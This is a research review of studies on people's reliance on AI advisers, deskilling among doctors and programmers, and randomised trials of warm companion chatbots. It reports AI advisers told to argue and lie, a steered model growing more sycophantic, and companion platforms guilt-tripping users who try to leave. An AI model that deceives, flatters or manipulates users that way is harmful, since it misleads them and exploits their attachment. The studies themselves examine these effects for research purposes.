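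*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested good and bad advice in the same experiments. The 1,372 participants solved reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. They could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either a correct or an incorrect answer. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants scored 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting it also raised their confidence, even after it had made mistakes.

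Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading a defined task, such as doing a sum on a calculator. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. The theory goes further than the accuracy figures, which show that people followed the chatbot but not how carefully they read its answers. A participant who worked through a persuasive but mistaken argument and accepted it would get the same score as one who copied the answer without reading the argument. Better evidence of low scrutiny is that people followed the chatbot more if they trusted AI more, liked effortful thought less or scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Those are correlations, however, and people's trust in AI could come from good experiences with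 it.

The two effects found by Shaw and Nave also allow a rough calculation of when access to the chatbot pays. If it is right with probability *p*, and people follow it to the same extent whatever its overall accuracy, the average change in their score is:

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is positive when *p* is above 0.375, so on these problems even people who checked the chatbot's answers as little as the participants did would have done better with a chatbot that was right 40 per cent of the time than with none. They would have gained more by rejecting its mistakes, as the insurance assessor could in the earlier example.

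To answer the objection that deferring to the adviser is rational, an experiment must give participants some way of knowing how good the adviser is. Researchers can tell them its accuracy or reveal the correct answers as they go along. It also helps to know how confident participants were in their own answers before they saw the advice, because abandoning a correct answer they were sure of is harder to defend than replacing a guess. If participants keep following an adviser that has repeatedly been wrong, its general reputation does little to justify their choice.

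Cohen and colleagues used such a design and found that people deferred too little. They gave 27 people visual puzzles, recorded their answers, then showed them an AI system's answer and told them the system had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, but if the 76 per cent figure held for these puzzles, participants would have done far better by accepting every AI answer. They were less likely to switch if they had been confident in their own answer, which is sensible only if confident people are right more often. The sample was small, but it is enough to show that people don't defer to AI in every setting.

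### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants repeated experience with an AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, on which they did no better than chance. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was helpful (always right), mixed (right half the time) or unhelpful (always wrong). In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants adopted its answer.

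| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers revealed? | Participant's view of the fifth question | After helpful advice | After mixed advice | After unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | Sure, and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | Sure, and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
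| 4 | Human | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. The clearest evidence comes from Experiment 3, which randomly assigned people to receive this feedback or not. With feedback, 67 per cent followed an adviser that had been helpful, and 21 per cent followed one that had given four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

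In the fifth conversation of experiment 3, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the participant had been about 95 per cent sure of. Of the participants who had learned to trust a reliable adviser, 67 per cent let it talk them out of that answer. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. Mistakes by usually reliable advisers will become a more common situation as models improve.

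Trust also started high. Jones and colleagues compared people's responses over the course of the conversations and found that advisers mostly kept or lost influence, and seldom had to earn it. This fits the assumption in Biswas's simulation that people who don't verify answers fail to discover errors. In experiment 2, participants rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed it just as readily.

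Existing knowledge offered some protection. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated that when participants were only 50 per cent confident, AI advisers had almost no advantage when arguing for the truth rather than against it. At 90 per cent confidence, the advantage was about 17 percentage points. People are therefore worst at spotting bad advice on subjects they know little about, where they most need advice. AI advisers that flattered the participant also succeeded more often. Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so some of the flattery may have been a response to people who were already being persuaded.

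In experiment 4, participants talked either to GPT-5 or to another member of the public, without being told which. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human 65 per cent. A helpful record raised the AI's influence from 55 to 90 per cent, but made no clear difference for humans. One explanation is that people expect software to behave more consistently than a person. Another is that the human advisers argued badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and when defending a true answer they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. The experiment compares a capable model with untrained people who had to defend positions they often didn't hold, so it doesn't show that people would prefer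 a chatbot to a doctor or an accountant.

These advisers were also unusual because Jones and colleagues had told them to persuade, and to lie if necessary. An ordinary assistant might admit doubt or give way when challenged. On the other hand, real users rarely get feedback as quick and clear as the participants did. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about changing careers may wait years for the result, and even then won't know how the other choice would have turned out.

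### Using chatbots for medical decisions

Outside the laboratory, people also have to describe their problem before they can get advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a scenario about a patient, then had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

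When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

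The main problems were incomplete information from users and inconsistent advice from the models, rather than too much trust. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

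Users then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users included one in their final answers only about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct, and the user listed 1.3, of which 39 per cent were correct. If users had been able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, much more than 39 per cent of the conditions they listed would have been correct. This looks like what Guo and colleagues call a discrimination loss, and it arose because people dropped good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

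AI helped the medical students in the rheumatology trial a great deal but did not help the public in this one. Training may explain some of the difference, since a student knows which symptoms matter and what a plausible diagnosis looks like, but the cases and the models also differed. Far more capable models have since replaced the three that Bean and colleagues tested, and a model that asked better questions could recover much of the missing information. This has to be tested on people, because when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the models scored better and the results only weakly predicted how real users would do.

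### Explanations and the order of advice

An explanation should help people reject bad advice if it lets them see where the reasoning goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues found that this depends on the task. They gave the law-school logic questions to 80 people in four groups. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5 per cent, 24 points less than those who also read its explanation. The AI's explanations raised the share of its errors that people corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. Explanations by human experts helped less, and people who read them scored 55.5 per cent. Showing the model's estimated probability for each option didn't help.

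Explanations did not make people more accurate on visual puzzles. The 27 people who had seen the AI's answer then read an explanation or saw a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system. Their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who saw the AI's answers did much better than those working alone, but no form of explanation added a reliable improvement. One possible reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument line by line, whereas a fluent description of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the pattern itself. An interface that makes people more confident but no more accurate is a poor remedy for overreliance, though the size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

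Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that they can reduce overreliance. Evidence from online shopping suggests why the order might matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary influenced people more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

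This is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI affects their decisions. It also suggests that websites could reduce the influence of AI summaries by putting them below the material they summarise rather than above it, as search engines often do. But there is no correct opinion of a dog lead, so the experiment can't show that people who relied on the summary were making a mistake.

### Advisers that sometimes stay silent

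An AI system could also avoid giving bad advice by abstaining when it is unsure. Whether this helps depends partly on how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group learned that the system advised selectively, and for two decisions saw only a message that no advice was available. Both groups then received advice on two final decisions.

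Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of the final advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. Those who sometimes received no advice reported less mental effort and remained as willing to accept the system's suggestions, while those who received advice every time became less willing.

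Because all the advice in this experiment was sound, greater acceptance was harmless. It would not be harmless with an adviser that makes mistakes. Suppose an AI system gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and self-rated experts accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment. The result depends on which answers the system withholds:

| Policy | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers given | Right answers accepted |
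|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises | 20 | 7.6 | 80 | 30.6 |
| Withholds 25 at random | 15 | 8.0 | 60 | 32.0 |
| Withholds 15 wrong and 10 right | 5 | 2.7 | 70 | 37.3 |

When an AI system withholds advice at random, people accept slightly more mistakes, because they become more receptive to the advice it still gives. If it withholds mainly wrong answers, people accept about two-thirds fewer mistakes. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random to isolate people's reaction to abstention, so their trial supports the claim that some users will tolerate it but doesn't show whether a real system can abstain when its advice would be wrong.

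### Asking several AI systems

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether people make more accurate predictions when they consult several AI systems instead of one. The 348 participants, recruited in Japan, did tasks such as predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or wanted to see a speed-dating partner again. They saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time. With three advisers instead of one, participants' accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task and from about 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task. Three advisers did not clearly improve predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and five were no better than three on any task.

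People were much more likely to keep their first answer when one of the three advisers dissented, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the income task, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90 per cent of the time when all three advisers gave it, but only 46 per cent of the time when the advisers were split. People whose first answer was right kept it 60 per cent of the time when two advisers were wrong, but only 21 per cent of the time when all three were.

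Tsuchiya and Baba used simple statistical models chosen for their varied predictions. Commercial chatbots learn from much of the same text and may share more of their mistakes, so agreement between them may be weaker evidence than it appears. All three leading models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried failed on the hardest film question, about the vehicle a character drives. Anyone who consulted all three would still not have had the right answer, and if the wrong answers had matched, they would have had more reason to believe them.

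## Studies of skill loss and disengagement at work

Deskilling leaves someone less able to work without AI, whereas accepting one wrong answer does harm once. Researchers can detect skill loss in an experienced doctor by comparing her current performance with her past performance. A trainee who never acquired the skill has no such baseline, so researchers have to compare him with similar trainees who learned without AI.

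### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

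| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, no AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they did.

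Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but more than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the examination. Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its rate in the first three months had been unusually high.

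The results with AI on are a further reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. Yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had previously found without it, though that difference could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either their skills had declined so much that AI couldn't make up for the loss, or something else, such as the extra patients, had lowered detection throughout the second period. Data from centres that had the same surge of patients but no AI would help decide between these explanations.

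If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how we should read trials of the software. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, reported detection rates of 59.1 per cent with AI and 46.6 per cent without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in such trials could come from doctors used to AI doing worse without it.

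*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a better design. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
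|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear lasting change in either direction. The result for experienced doctors offers limited reassurance, because the margin of uncertainty allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also had no measurable benefit for these doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian doctors knew that the software had been removed permanently, whereas the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it, which may have made it harder to stay alert.

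*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. That study is too weak to establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse, but it justifies running better trials.

### Programmers who learned less

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, 52 programmers had to use Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that was new to all of them. Half could consult a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone could search the web, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

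The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz and wasn't reliably faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the AI group had less practice at this. The median participant in that group ran into one error, compared with three in the group without AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

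| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

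People who used AI to understand the code learned about as much as those who had no AI, or more. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so thinking about the code seems to matter more than typing it. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The groups were also very small. To find out whether asking questions protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask them.

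Skill loss may be smaller in real jobs than in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. They told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so participants had little reason to learn Trio, and the session took about an hour. A programmer who expected to use Trio for years might have read the AI's code more closely.

Programmers now often use agents, which edit the code themselves and leave the user less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave 54 computing students either an agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, and asked them to build a variant of noughts and crosses. The agent users finished sooner and their games worked better, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Some of those questions tested only whether they remembered what the code contained, which is easier for someone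 who wrote it. The agent users were clearly worse on every type of question except predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is arguably the type closest to a programmer's actual work.

The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code, the chatbot users did better. The adjusted comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because students who built equally good games with less help may have been better programmers to begin with, in ways the short background quiz didn't measure.

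Weaker programmers using an agent also handed in work as accurate as that of stronger ones, but understood it less. A manager who judges trainees by their finished work could therefore miss the problem, but a test without AI might reveal it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a pattern in their practice records that might distinguish those who used AI instead of practising from those who used it to practise better. Most users who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly, but this link did not appear among users who had qualified for leading student competitions. The study suggests that tests without AI select people who use AI to learn, though these people may also have been more determined from the start.

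*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants solving logic puzzles used AI more when access was cheaper. Those who asked for help did worse after it was withdrawn, though people who ask for help may already be struggling.

### How AI can raise output and reduce learning

Many experiments have found that AI makes workers more productive. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, built a simple web server 55.8 per cent faster than those without it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems, and note that less experienced workers usually gain the most.

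These results don't contradict the evidence on learning, because they measure what people produce with AI, while the learning studies measure what they can do without it. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of consultants with no technical background who could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it. The study compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger without building muscle.

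Workers do not always have to choose between output and learning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI and were no worse afterwards, perhaps because the software only highlighted areas on the screen and they still had to handle the camera and judge what they saw. In the Trio experiment, the four people who let AI write everything were the fastest, but those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer and scored 26 points higher on the quiz.

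We don't know how these effects add up over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while companies' usage logs cover huge numbers of people but show the work they do, not the skills they gain. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is already eroding learning across the workforce.

### When a lost skill matters

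Losing a skill can be harmless. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but most drivers rarely need to do so unaided. The loss becomes harmful when the technology fails or disappears. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

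A simple calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose AI raises a worker's output by 20 per cent when it is available, but deskilling lowers her output by 30 per cent when it isn't. If AI is unavailable for a fraction *f* of her work, the average change is:

20(1 − *f*) − 30*f* per cent

This is positive as long as *f* is below 0.4. Few office workers lose access to their software for two days a week, so in this example the deskilling would do little harm overall. The Polish figures would lead to a different conclusion if AI had caused the whole change. Even using AI for every patient would then give a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, below the original 28.4.

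The calculation treats all lost output alike, which is wrong when one mistake can kill someone. It also assumes that the worker can still tell when the AI is wrong. In the Trio experiment, the poor results on finding errors are therefore more worrying than forgotten commands, which a programmer can look up.

The remedy depends on whether someone lost the skill or never had it. An accountant who has forgotten a procedure can probably relearn it faster than a newcomer could learn it, and an employer could schedule regular practice without AI. Such practice would be much harder to arrange if nobody in the firm had ever learned the procedure.

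### Effort, boredom and interest in the work

People who do worse without AI may have kept the skill but stopped trying. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the Polish doctors became less motivated and less focused. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by giving people fraction problems they could skip without penalty. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers, but they lost access to it without warning before the last three problems.

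| Last three problems | After using AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: solved | 57% | 74% |
| Experiment 1: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but not weak participants in the other group who had copied the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could be due to chance.

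In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications did about as well as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores on the first test, so a difference in ability is less likely to explain the results, but that test had only three easy problems and was a poor measure of who perseveres with hard ones. People who had copied answers had also practised less, which could explain some of their mistakes without any loss of motivation.

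In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that people who had written something with AI and then did another task alone felt less interested and more bored. Their work with AI was better, but the improvement didn't carry over to the task they did alone. That task may have felt tedious because they had just had help. Even so, the boredom would be a problem for employers whose staff have to do some tasks without AI.

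In an earlier experiment on effort by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs. According to Big Think, those with better AI spent less time on each CV and didn't improve with practice, while those with worse AI stayed more alert and got better at the task. Boredom could explain this result, but the incentive models also predict that people will check a better AI less.

AI doesn't always reduce motivation. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* draws on a theory that people stay interested in their work when they feel competent and free to make their own decisions. AI could weaken both feelings by taking over the decisions, or strengthen them by helping someone do a task they couldn't do before. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a review, cites a study in which Iranian learners of English helped by ChatGPT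 wrote more accurately and were more motivated than a comparison group. Students who can see themselves improving may react differently from employees who approve AI drafts all day. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links employees' work with AI to their engagement through how meaningful they find their work and how confident they are in their own creativity.

How people divide work with AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a 2026 study of writers, found that several ways of sharing the work saved time, but that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages could make them less satisfied and their writing worse. Stronger writers may suffer more from a passive role, so an employer who has AI write every first draft could harm the work of its best staff most.

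## Randomised trials of AI companionship

Emotional dependence is harder to study in an experiment than overreliance or lost skills, because researchers can't assign people to become fond of a chatbot. But they can randomise how warm the chatbot is, what people discuss with it, or whether people may use one.

### Turning a model's warmth up and down

The largest of these trials comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest claimed feelings and experiences, talked about itself and behaved as if it cared about the user. They also randomised whether people discussed their own lives or UK policy, and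 whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

All five versions were the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, and differed only in one adjustment. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in many steps before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one businesslike, to find an extra list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one of the steps makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Adding half of it has a smaller effect. The trial multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it, so the 0 setting left the model unchanged.

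Instructing the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override such an instruction by asking for a different style. When they did so in simulated conversations, models with written instructions changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

Turning up the dial made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of settings. Some of the effects reported below may therefore be a response to flattery.

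### Less enjoyment, more attachment

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, and every Friday they answered questions about attachment. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The model is engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
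| The model is helpful | +0.2 | Gap stayed about the same |
| I feel connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warm versions |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warm versions |
| The model is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Gap stayed about the same |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

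The gap between how engaging people found the warm and cold versions of the model shrank, partly because they tired of the warm ones and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Appeal and attachment were both highest at 0.5 on the dial and lower at full strength.

The theory of wanting and liking predicts falling enjoyment and growing attachment in people who are becoming dependent. But the evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for falling enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking whether people were sad that the week's conversations had ended, and the rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. The rise may therefore reflect sadness about the ending rather than growing attachment. The difference between warm and cold versions is better evidence, because both groups faced the same ending.

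Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and found that 23 per cent wanted the model more while liking it less. Even tiny changes counted, so this figure isn't a rate of dependence. Liking fell for 41 per cent of participants and wanting rose for 68 per cent, so about 28 per cent would have shown this pattern by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed their own lives with a warm version, one more showed it than among people who discussed policy with a cold version.

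At the end of the month, participants could say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44 per cent chose to do it. Warm versions drew no more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who did so, 16 per cent felt worse about the model afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

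A separate trial helps to show whether repetition matters. Its 1,506 participants talked to one of the five versions once and answered more questions a month later. Warmth then made no clear difference to whether they planned to seek AI companionship or believed that AI systems are conscious. Four weeks with a warm version had raised that belief by 5 points. The odds of people saying goodbye were also about half as high after one conversation as after a month of them. But people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so those who signed up for a month of conversations may have differed from the start.

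Warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) for emotional health, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.05, and 0.04 for social health, with a range of −0.02 to 0.10. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small, so these ranges are consistent only with very small average effects. Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

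The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their own lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. The personal group was no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, whereas the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful, without doing direct harm. That suggestion relies on comparing the two trials. Everyone in the main trial used AI for a month, so that trial alone can't show how a warm chatbot compares with no chatbot.

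### How warm ordinary models have become

The dial can also be used to judge models that people already use. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for relationship-seeking and found that scores rose by almost one point a year. The uncertainty range is 0.69 to 1.21, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The typical model from 2025 was about as warm as the steered model with the dial set to 0.28.

At a setting of 0.28, typical models are a little over halfway from the ordinary Llama model (0) to the setting at which attachment peaked (0.5). Raising the setting from 0 to 1 adds about 2.4 points to the score, so moving from 0.28 to 0.5 adds roughly half a point. If the past trend continued, typical models would cover that distance in about six months. Developers could have changed course since the trend was measured, and people's tastes may change as they get used to warmer models. Kirk and colleagues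 scored replies to prompts they had designed to bring out relationship-seeking, so the scores don't show how often it occurs in replies to ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe.

De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics made people stay longer.

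### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. All nine resulting groups used AI.

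The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded among heavy users. It also reported that people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four main outcomes (loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use).

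Part of the difference may arise because the March version compared people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time, even though the conditions affected how long people used it. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4.

To see how this can mislead, suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, and text and voice users both average 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 4. Text users average four minutes of talking a day and voice users six. Within each group, each extra minute goes with a loneliness score 0.03 higher, because lonelier people talk for longer. A text user who talks for six minutes will score about 2.26, and a voice user who talks for six minutes will score 2.20. If we compare only people who talk for six minutes, voice seems to reduce loneliness by 0.06, even though it has no effect.

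Both versions found that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This result is correlational, although it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues assigned people to a voice and a topic and set a minimum of five minutes, but participants decided how long to use the chatbot, and their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28.

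Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of the selection effect. This adjustment doesn't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week, that made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. To find out whether heavy use does harm, a trial would have to assign some people to long daily conversations and others to short ones.

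Average loneliness and time spent with other people also fell slightly over the month across all groups. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could be responsible, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

### A fall in preference for human support

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 28 days of daily conversations with an AI about personal topics, people's preference for talking to a human about personal issues had fallen by 10.3 per cent, and their preference for talking to an AI had risen by 11.6 per cent. These figures come from the same 981 people as the MIT and OpenAI trial, so they aren't independent evidence. They also have the same problem, because they compare people before and after a trial that had no group without AI.

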